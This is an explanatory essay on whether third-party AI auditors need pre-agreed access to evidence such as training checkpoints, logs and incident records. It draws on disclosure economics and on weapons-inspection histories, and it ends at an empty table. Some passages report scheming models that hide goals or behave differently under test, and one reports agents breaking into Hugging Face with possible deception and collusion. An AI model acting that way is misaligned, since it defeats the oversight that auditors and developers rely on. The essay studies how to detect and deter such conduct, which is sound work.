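# Whether third-party AI auditors need pre-agreed access rights to evidence

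## What does an AI auditor need to see, and who can refuse it?

A third-party AI auditor is an organisation outside an AI company that checks the company's models, practices or claims. A public dispute in December 2026 came close to a case of a company refusing an auditor's request for evidence, such as the logs of a training run. Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, complained that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, that outside auditors already had access to the company's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research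 en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused.

Anyone who wants to rely on Apollo's findings has to know what the team needed, what it got, and whether OpenAI was free to say no. OpenAI is here the audited party, the body whose conduct the auditor checks; in an arms inspection or an election it would be a state or an electoral authority. Apollo's people are embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. That is still unusual. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, wrote that most outside assessments rested on public information and publicly available products, and argued that these cannot support meaningful assurance. (Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the conclusion.)

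### What each kind of evidence can settle

How much an auditor needs to see depends on what it wants to find out. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took this view in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). A researcher who suspects an application of unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs. Estimating what a criminal could do with a stolen model requires far more access, and one group told the agency that auditors doing this should have the same access as the thief.

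The released model shows how the product behaves when people use it. Auditors usually study it through black-box access, which means they send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the weaknesses of this method. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

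White-box access adds the model's internals, which include its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). It lets an auditor look for capabilities the model has but does not show, since a little further training may bring out a capability that ordinary questions never reach. Gradients, which measure how the output shifts with small changes elsewhere in the computation, let the auditor search for failures that a black-box tester could find only by guessing. Apollo Research (2026) gave another reason for white-box access, which is that some models can tell a test from real use and adapt their behaviour to it, so a deceptive model could look harmless to anyone who can only question it. A company can give this access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever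 analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

Even complete access to a finished model does not show an auditor how it developed during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the case for also examining earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended and hides the fact. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses shrewdly when to misbehave and humans cannot follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Midway through training, one of these conditions may not hold yet, so a checkpoint from that stage could openly show what the final model conceals. Apollo thinks this is likely but calls itself very uncertain. It also intends to carry out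 such assessments, which is a reason to treat its enthusiasm with some care.

A company can run a fixed set of the auditor's tests on a checkpoint and send back the results, or it can give the auditor access to the checkpoint. Access is more useful because the auditor can then investigate anything odd.

A checkpoint test shows only how the model behaves on that test. To find out whether training itself rewarded the bad behaviour, an auditor needs the training records: the datasets, the practice tasks, the programs that score the model's attempts, and the transcripts of those attempts. The answer affects the remedy, because a company can remove one broken dataset fairly easily, but a general pressure spread across hundreds of practice tasks is much harder to fix. Apollo would also like to see a log of the developer's own interventions. For example, engineers might notice alarming passages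 in the reasoning a model writes before answering, and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but many rounds of it come close to training the model to write reassuring thoughts, and an auditor with only the final transcripts couldn't tell that this had happened. Records of the company's internal evaluations would show whether it softened or held back a bad result before publishing.

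Companies also use models for their own coding and research, sometimes before any public release. Logs of this internal use record what a model did on real work rather than on tasks set by testers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, lists four areas of study, including whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal deployment.

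When something has gone wrong, an auditor needs the incident records to establish what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, then set out what an independent inquiry should establish. According to The Decoder, this included which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were running, how an agent's reasoning changed along the way, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether copies of the model colluded. An auditor can stage a similar situation afterwards, but that would not establish what happened in the original incident. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, which an investigator would need the training records to determine.

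An auditor can learn from written safety procedures what the company was supposed to do, and from meeting records and sign-offs whether it did. Testing the model can't show whether anybody acts on a failed test. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company from one component, since risk also comes from its hardware and how it makes decisions.

Staff are another source of evidence. Engineers know why decisions were made and which records exist, and an outsider must learn what exists before it can ask for it. But what staff say is often hard to use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish information from employee conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In practice, interviews under these terms mostly help the auditor find documents.

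### Four bases of access, and who can end each

An access right entitles an auditor to see specified evidence and, unlike a permission, cannot lawfully or contractually be withdrawn at will by the audited party. The difference is easy to miss because the company runs the servers and can lock out any auditor within minutes in either case. But the terms of access determine whether the lockout is a breach, and therefore what the auditor can do next.

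When an auditor's access depends on goodwill, the company can end it the same day without giving a reason. METR's early work relied on such access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation asked readers not to regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because the work had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements require the evaluator to keep information confidential, but do not by themselves oblige the company to show anything. A letter from an individual member of the US Congress is also only a request. Rep. Casar's office published one in which he told OpenAI that it had "failed to release the logs" he had asked for after the July incidents. OpenAI answered his request with other material.

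A contract ends when its term runs out, when one side gives the required notice, or when one side breaks it and accepts the consequences. An auditor's access could therefore last days or years. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because, as Brundage and colleagues note, companies grant deep access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A contract also may not give the auditor a right to everything it covers. Apollo has agreed terms with OpenAI for four months of work, but Infobae reported that OpenAI may withhold information it considers unfeasible to share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo can see that information only with OpenAI's permission.

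A published standard or pledge is weaker in law but may be stronger in public. A company can quickly rewrite its own pledge or drop a voluntary standard that somebody else wrote, and doing so harms its reputation only if people notice. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would have access like an employee's. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet the pledge, and hoped that they were a step towards it.

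Access rights set by statute are the slowest to undo. Repeal requires a legislature to act in public, which usually takes months or years, though a regulator can weaken a duty sooner by not enforcing it and a court can narrow it. NTIA gave the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. A platform cannot cancel this duty, though it can delay complying or go to court.

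Consent-based verification is checking that can continue only while the audited party cooperates. Audits that rely on goodwill or pledges are consent-based. So are audits under contracts that the company can leave with few consequences, and a statutory right that nobody enforces has much the same effect.

### Restriction, withdrawal and the freedom to publish

Withdrawal ends an auditor's access, while restriction narrows it as the audit continues. Restriction is harder for outsiders to spot, because the auditor may still deliver a report that the company can cite. The auditor can guard against this by declaring a scope limitation, which is a statement in the report of the evidence it needed but did not get.

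Whether a limit on access counts as a restriction depends on what access the auditor had before. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and set the terms itself. According to Fortune (2026), they had a few days on site and a window of roughly one week, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope looks to have been narrow from the start rather than reduced later. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI is harder to classify. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) presents Apollo as complaining that the pilot was narrowed, while Chen spoke of the initial access OpenAI had planned, which would mean that more was to follow. If the agreement does not say what access Apollo should have by now, both descriptions could be honest.

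Access to evidence and freedom to publish also don't always go together. Anyone who tests a public chatbot can usually write what they like about it but sees very little. In its early pilots, METR saw unreleased work but had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes deliberate tiers of access at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrow reviews there and needs permission to publish the results, while evaluators a tier higher see more and need no approval to publish.

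A redaction right lets the audited company remove information from a report before publication, which gives it less control than a veto but more than if the auditor could publish freely. Its effect depends on the grounds it allows. Removing customer data does little damage to a finding, but if the company can remove the evidence behind the finding, readers have to take the auditor's word for it. Allowing the auditor to say that something is missing helps them a good deal.

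### What "pre-agreed" means

Under pre-agreed access, the parties decide before the audit starts, and before either side knows what it will find, which evidence the auditor may see, over what period, and on what grounds the company may refuse. The timing matters because a company may be willing to share its training logs in principle but much less willing once the auditor's questions show where the inquiry is heading. The agreement keeps the company bound to its original terms if it later wants to narrow or stop the audit.

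An access agreement also binds the auditor. If it fixes a list of documents, the auditor cannot demand another because of a new suspicion unless the agreement allows for that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge, which is a reason for the agreement to include a way to widen the search as well as a list.

Even when access is agreed in advance, the company knows more about its own systems than the auditor does, and it may bargain to exclude the very thing it is worried about. A company can also pledge access long before an audit and still be free to revoke it at will.

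Whether auditors need pre-agreed access rights to produce reliable findings probably depends on the claim. A single black-box transcript, obtained without anyone's agreement, may be enough to show that a model will help with a crime. To show that training never rewarded deception, an auditor needs records that only the company holds, so it matters a great deal whether the company can withdraw access.

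Pre-agreed access rights may not be enough. An auditor can have full rights and still lack the time, skill or independence to use them, or find that nobody kept the relevant logs. Apollo concedes that it is not clear how to test for scheming correctly even with perfect access. The company may also break the agreement.

Agreed access rights might at least make a refusal visible. Meinke and Chen argued in public about access without either naming a refused request, and readers could not tell what, if anything, OpenAI had withheld. A written list of what Apollo was entitled to see might have settled that quickly. But a record of requests may be enough, even without an agreed right. Casar had no agreed right to the incident logs, but because he had asked for them in a letter, he could say exactly what was missing.

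## How much is a clean report worth when the audited party chose the evidence?

In a clean report, the auditor states that it found no serious problem. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the audit was to catch a problem if there was one. A company that chooses what the auditor sees also determines much of that likelihood. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect.

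The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI companies have a serious problem, such as a model that deceives the people overseeing it. Without further information, the chance that any one of them has a problem is 20%. Assume also that auditors raise no false alarms, so all 800 sound companies get clean reports.

An audit that catches 90% of problems misses 20 of the 200. That makes 820 clean reports, 20 of them wrong, so a company with a clean report has about a 2.4% chance of a problem. An audit that catches only 30% misses 140, and the chance is 14.9%. If the company steers the auditor away from the problem and the audit catches 5%, the chance is 19.2%, which is hardly better than having no audit. With p for the starting chance and d for the share of problems the audit catches, the formula is:

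chance of a problem after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The result depends on the starting chance, which is a guess. After a clean report from the 90% audit, a starting chance of 50% falls to about 9%, and one of 5% falls to about 0.5%. The assumption about false alarms matters less. If auditors wrongly accused 5% of the sound companies, the 2.4% would rise only to 2.6%, although nearly one accusation in five would be mistaken.

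A company can steer an auditor without lying or falsifying records. Suppose a company has a problem, and each of its training runs has a 30% chance of showing signs of it. The company has done ten runs, and the auditor has time to examine three. If the auditor picks the runs at random, it has about a 66% chance of catching the problem. If the company picks, it can find three runs that show no signs of the problem in all but about one case in 600.

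Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product, cannot misreport them, and faces a buyer who can take in only a few. He shows the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest item shown, so the selection does not fool her. The reader of an audit report can do the same only if the auditor discloses who chose the runs. A reader who wrongly believes that the auditor chose freely may accept a figure of 2.4% when the right one is 19.2%.

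### Refusal as evidence

Adverse inference means treating a refusal to show evidence as some evidence of a problem. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have a problem, and that 60% of those refuse an auditor's request, compared with 10% of the sound companies. Then 120 companies with a problem and 80 sound companies refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 60%.

Now suppose that nobody agreed on anything beforehand and refusals are easy to excuse. Sound companies turn auditors away because the lawyers are nervous, the engineers are busy, or the request came in the week of a product launch. If half of the sound companies refuse, 400 of them join the 120 with a problem, and a refusal raises the chance of a problem only to about 23%. Companies with a problem will probably use the same excuses, but even if 90% of them refused, the figure would be only 31%.

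The main theoretical case for agreeing on access in advance is that it can make a later refusal stronger evidence of a problem. That evidence is stronger the more often companies with a problem refuse compared with companies without one, and an agreement can widen that gap by settling innocent objections early. If the parties have already decided how the auditor will read sensitive logs without copying them, the company can't plausibly cite secrecy later. Vague exceptions would undo much of this. OpenAI's terms with Apollo let OpenAI withhold what it considers unfeasible to share, which leaves room for many innocent refusals, and so for refusals that hide a problem but look the same.

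Sound companies also gain from the agreement. If only 10% of them refuse access, letting the auditor in lowers the estimated chance that a company has a problem from 20% to 10%, before the auditor has looked at anything. If half of them refuse, the chance falls only to about 17%.

### Would companies open up anyway?

A result in economics suggests that nobody should need an access right. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that his statement allows, he does best by telling them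 everything.

Economists call this unravelling. Companies with excellent records would open them, good ones would follow to avoid being mistaken for mediocre ones, and progressively worse ones would follow for the same reason. In the example, no sound company would refuse, so a refusal would mean a 100% chance of a problem. Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing and anyone can check it, a law that compels disclosure adds little to a law against lying.

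Anyone can open a box and count the apples, but outsiders can't check a company's statement about how it trained a model unless somebody sees the training records. The argument therefore assumes the access that is in dispute. It also assumes that the ban on lying works. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* restates the result with the condition that anti-fraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

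Grossman also considered goods whose quality a seller cannot easily prove. The seller can offer a warranty, and buyers conclude that anyone who offers less than a full one is hiding something. An AI company could likewise promise to pay for the harm its models do. This might work for small, visible failures, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company owns or for damage that nobody can trace to a particular model.

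Unravelling also requires buyers to be sure that the seller knows what is in the box. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. He explained that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller's results were bad or inconclusive.

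An AI company can likewise hide evidence by saying that it never ran the test or didn't keep the logs, though some companies that say this will be telling the truth. An access right doesn't help much here without a duty to keep records. It could even do harm, since a company that expects auditors to read its logs has a reason to write fewer of them.

Disclosure may also harm the company that discloses. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, distinguished information that only changes what investors think from proprietary information, whose release may change what the firm earns, and offered an explanation of why managers disclose selectively even when they can prove what they say. An AI company's training methods are plainly proprietary, so a sound company may have a good reason not to publish them. Showing them to one auditor under a duty of confidence does much less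 harm. The better the terms protect secrets, the less reason a sound company has to refuse access, and the more a refusal suggests that the company has a problem to hide.

Leaks may not reliably substitute for access. Schaefer (2022) found that more frequent leaks can either weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to withhold information. They make it harder for managers to hide what they know, but they also raise the share price of a firm that stays silent and has no leak, because investors take the silence as a good sign. A company that employs many potential whistleblowers may get more credit for its silence than it deserves.

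### Refusing in order to be misread

Sometimes the refusing party wants to leave others guessing. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled a large power that may attack a small one, which can try to acquire advanced weapons and can admit or refuse inspectors. Some leaders of the large power would attack in any case and some never would. The rest are opportunists, who attack if they learn that the small power is unarmed. An unarmed country therefore has a reason to refuse inspection, since doubt protects it. (The authors' example is Iraq in the late 1990s, which no longer had the weapons it let others suspect.)

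In this model, unravelling can fail even though inspections are cheap and never wrong, because inspectors can count weapons but can't see intentions. If an armed country reveals its arsenal, the large power may conclude that the regime is reckless and attack, so armed countries may also prefer to refuse inspection. One possible outcome is that every country refuses. In the AI example, both refusal rates would then be 100%, so a refusal would leave the chance of a problem at its initial 20%.

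In another possible outcome of the same model, everybody discloses. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what each side expects the other to infer from a refusal. A rule agreed in advance might push both sides towards disclosure, though Baliga and Sjöström did not test this inference from their model. They are wary of compulsory inspection, because a weak country that knows inspectors will expose it has more reason to arm. For some values of the model's parameters, both sides are better off when the large power is left in doubt, even though it sometimes attacks by mistake.

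The parallel with countries is loose, because companies have less to fear from being seen as weak. But an AI company might want investors and rivals to overestimate its unreleased models, and an auditor's report could correct that impression. If the company refused access for that reason, it would be a mistake to infer that it was hiding a safety problem.

### Does anybody see the refusal and act on it?

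In Grossman's model, buyers can see when a seller has left the label blank. In Milgrom's, the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and Milgrom says that full disclosure depends on this. An AI company usually refuses an auditor's request in a private meeting, often under a confidentiality agreement. If the refusal stays private, outsiders have no reason to change their view of the company, and if the company can also cite a clean report on the evidence it did show, their view may become much more favorable.

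Many people who use AI products would not know there was evidence to ask for. Li, Peitz and Zhao studied a market in which some consumers don't know that an ingredient is harmful, so they infer nothing when a company doesn't mention it. For a given set of firms in the market, mandatory disclosure makes these consumers better off. They distinguish a policy that only informs people that an ingredient is harmful from one that also informs them how much of it the product contains. Requiring auditors to report when a company refuses to provide evidence, and to explain plainly what that evidence would have shown, would be like the weaker policy and would not reveal the company's trade secrets.

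Seeing a company refuse to provide evidence is of little use unless somebody responds. In Grossman's model, buyers pay less to a seller who stays silent. But many of the people whom a dangerous AI model could hurt buy nothing from its developer, and a customer who puts the chance of a serious problem at 60% may keep the subscription because the product is useful. If nobody with leverage responds, a company with a problem loses nothing by refusing, even if the refusal makes the problem look more likely. Large customers, insurers and regulators could respond, and so could the auditor, by declining to issue a clean report. Financial auditors have formal rules for doing this when evidence is missing.

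These two conditions for adverse inference look the weakest in practice. Even in the public dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, readers had no specific refusal from which to draw an inference.

### After access ends

A clean report also goes out of date. In the earlier example, a good audit lowered the chance of a problem at the company from 20% to 2.4%. If the auditor then loses access, and each month brings a 2% chance of a new problem that nobody finds or fixes, the chance after a year is 1 − (0.976 × 0.98¹²), or about 23%. It is back to 20% after roughly ten months. The old report keeps some value, since without it the chance after a year would be about 37%.

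The 2% figure is based on treating problems as accidents. Some are choices, such as skipping a safety test to meet a release date, and a company may choose differently once it knows nobody is looking. Economists and mathematicians study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch a party that gains from breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys uses of these models from arms control to auditing, and presents inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party influences the data.

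von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas that show what the timing of inspections is worth. Take two periods, one inspection, and a party that wants to break the rule once. Let an uncaught violation cost the inspector 1, and a caught one cost the violator 1. If the violator knows the date of the inspection, it breaks the rule in the other period and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector instead makes the visit in the first period with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second, its expected loss falls to one third. An access agreement should therefore fix the right to visit and leave the dates open. A company that picks the week of the audit has taken back much of what it gave.

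The inspector does even better when it can publicly commit to a random schedule, at least where a detected violation hurts both sides. In von Stengel's version of this game, the inspected party then obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain. Once it knows the last one has happened, it is free to break the rule in every remaining period. For an AI company that chooses whether to run its safety tests, the 2% a month could therefore be far too low after the auditor leaves. It may be about right for problems the company doesn't know it has, like a scheming model, because the threat of inspection can't deter accidents.

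The inspected party in this game can't turn the inspector away, and every inspection catches any violation under way. The model therefore shows how much a guaranteed right to inspect would be worth, but not whether anyone can get one. It also exaggerates the conflict between the two sides. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both players want to avoid false alarms, which gives a sound company a reason to agree in advance on how the auditor will test a suspicion before announcing it.

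### Renegotiating with an auditor who has already committed

A company can also narrow an audit by reopening the terms halfway through. Economists call this danger hold-up. In *The Hold-up Problem*, Che and Sákovics say it arises when one party makes an investment that pays off only within a particular relationship, and the other can then take part of the return.

An auditor makes many such investments. It puts staff through the company's security vetting, builds tools for the company's systems and turns down other clients. Suppose a full audit is worth 100 to the auditor in fees and findings, preparing for it costs 60, and finishing it costs another 20. Once the auditor has spent the 60, the company cuts the scope, so the audit is worth only 30. The auditor would never have started on those terms, but it now does better to finish, gaining 30 for a further 20, than to walk away with nothing.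 The company gets its report, and the narrower audit catches fewer problems.

A clean report is also worth less if the auditor expects the company to cut the scope. Such an auditor will spend less on preparation and rely on general-purpose tools, and its audit may catch 30% of problems instead of 90%. In the worked example, that raises the chance of a problem after a clean report from 2.4% to 14.9%, even though the company never refused anything.

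Hold-up is weaker if the auditor can leave and say why, because the company's own conduct could then lead others to suspect it has something to hide. The auditor can also hold up the company. If the company has shared its secrets and timed a product launch around the report, the auditor can demand more money in the final week. Both sides therefore have some reason to fix the terms early, but this helps only if the terms are hard to reopen.

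Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) found that simple fixed-price contracts, backed by ordinary legal remedies, can sometimes give both parties the right incentive to invest. They concluded that damages meant to compensate for the lost bargain work poorly when both sides have to invest, and their analysis supports specific performance, in which a court orders the party in breach to do what it promised. Such an order is also preferable for an audit because, if the audited party withholds promised logs, damages would pay the auditor for its wasted work, but the people relying on its report would still not know what the logs contained.

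## What happened when states cut back access for weapons inspectors?

A court can order a company to hand over the logs it promised, but no court can force a country to admit weapons inspectors. Governments have turned inspectors away many times, and the legal basis for inspection has varied. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspection. North Korea and Iran had joined a treaty that required it, Russia had negotiated the number of visits with the United States, and South Africa invited inspectors in. In some of these cases the facts later became known, so it is possible to check how accurately outsiders interpreted a refusal.

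### Iraq: any site, any time

UN Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and it could not seek nuclear weapons. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee most of this and gave the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that binds states whether or not they consent, and it kept an embargo on Iraqi oil, to last until Iraq complied.

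Obstruction began within weeks. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a base. The Council responded in August with resolution 707, which demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wished to see. A month later Iraqi forces held a team for four days in a Baghdad car park because it refused to return papers on the nuclear weapons programme. The Council backed the team, which left with the papers. In 1992 inspectors waited outside the Agriculture Ministry for more than two weeks, and the team Iraq finally let in found nothing.

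UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and some 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also found that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme. A few weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed much of the weapons work, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over about half a million pages of documents. Much of the best evidence came from suppliers and a defector, but inspectors could have done little with it without access to the sites.

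Inspectors' access shrank through exceptions. In 1996 UNSCOM agreed to send only small teams into places that Iraq called sensitive. Late in 1997 Iraq declared the presidential palaces off limits. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, negotiated a memorandum in February 1998 in which Iraq reaffirmed unrestricted access and the UN agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. Inspectors visited all eight that spring and found little. But by endorsing the memorandum, the Security Council accepted a separate procedure for places that Iraq had picked.

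Iraq stopped new inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October. In November, under threat of air strikes, it agreed to cooperate again. In December Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and he withdrew his staff hours before American and British bombing began. Inspectors did not return for almost four years. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying for Washington, and early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. So Iraq had at least one reason to refuse inspections other than hiding weapons.

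In November 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, cancelled the special treatment of the palaces and added a right to interview scientists in private. American troops were gathering nearby, and this time Iraq gave inspectors access to almost every site. They made more than 700 visits in under four months. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and had begun to destroy the missiles. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, still could not account for large quantities of them from the 1980s. He warned the Council not to assume that the unaccounted-for weapons existed, and estimated that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies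 invaded that month.

The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, without inspectors watching or proper records, so it had little proof when it later told the truth. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to keep believing he might have such weapons, which is the motive in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

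Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for seven years even though they had nearly unlimited access rights. Outsiders kept treating the obstruction as a sign of guilt for years after it had stopped being a good one. Iraq refused access both when it had weapons and when it had none, so a refusal alone was weak evidence of weapons. Its record of lying was a better reason for suspicion, though governments that wanted to remove Saddam had other reasons to think the worst.

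### North Korea: a refusal that meant what it seemed to

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which they declare all their nuclear material and the agency checks the declaration. North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so its decay products show roughly when it was separated. The agency's tests of samples from the separation plant indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste, and the composition of that waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

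In February 1993 Blix, who then headed the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency's standard agreement allows such inspections when ordinary ones do not yield enough information, but the state must agree to access to additional places. The agency's governing Board can then call on the state to act without delay. When the Board did this, North Korea answered that the sites were military and gave the three months' notice that any member must give to leave the treaty. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which, with China abstaining, only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day left.

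The agency could tell that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. It lost another way to find out in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor. The inspectors asked to set aside selected rods, because a rod's composition and its place in the core together show how long the reactor ran before anyone replaced the fuel. North Korea removed the rods without recording their places, and nobody could work out afterward where each had been.

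Under the Agreed Framework, a political deal made in October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed on site to monitor the freeze. The deal held until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and the oil shipments stopped. That December, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another political deal. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and tested a second device the next month. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium.

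Unlike Iraq's refusals, North Korea's refusal in 1993 was strong evidence of concealment. Inspectors had asked to visit two sites because of a specific contradiction in the country's declaration, which an honest state could easily have cleared up. The eight-year freeze covered only the sites named in the agreement, and North Korea pursued enrichment elsewhere.

### Iran and continuity of knowledge

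Iran has allowed inspections on several legal bases at once, so its case can show which kinds of access ended first. Its safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, covers the facilities it declares. In 2003 it also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access to undeclared places. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006 but never brought it into force.

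Iran applied it again from 2016 under the nuclear deal it had made the year before with the United States and other powers. The deal limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions and let inspectors monitor the workshops that make centrifuge parts. The Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution whose provisions end ten years after the deal's adoption, according to the text reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

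The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, ended the extra monitoring, and stopped giving the agency early notice of new plants. The cameras in the workshops kept running for a while, but Iran withheld the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the parties revived the deal. That year Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "recently significantly further declined" (quoted by Crisis Group). In June 2022 the Board censured Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran took down 27 cameras.

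Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of what inspectors are monitoring. An inspector weighs a cylinder of uranium, analyses a sample, seals the valve and points a camera at the storeroom. As long as the seal is intact and the footage is complete, the agency knows what is in the cylinder without opening it again. After a gap, the agency has to measure again, which works if the cylinder is still there but not for things that were made, used up or carried away in the meantime. If a workshop builds 500 centrifuges during the gap and sends them elsewhere, inspectors who later visit the workshop may find nothing to count. An AI auditor would have a similar problem if a company stopped saving checkpoints for three months and then resumed.

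Until June 2025 the agency still had good knowledge of Iran's declared uranium. It inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over the old undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to see the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing nine days later.

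The IAEA (2025) reported that it had itself stopped its field work in Iran for safety reasons, and that Iran had agreed. By the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a domestic decision could not alter Iran's treaty obligations and, as UN News (2025) reported, that the safeguards agreement remained in force.

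In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on practical steps to resume inspections at all declared facilities. Britain, France and Germany had already started the process that brought back the older UN sanctions on 28 September, and Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported that Iran would suspend the arrangement in response. On 20 November, about ten weeks after the Cairo agreement, the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran told Grossi the same day that the agreement was over. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work again.

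The table sets the agency's last firm knowledge against what it could say in late 2026.

| Subject | Last firm knowledge | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
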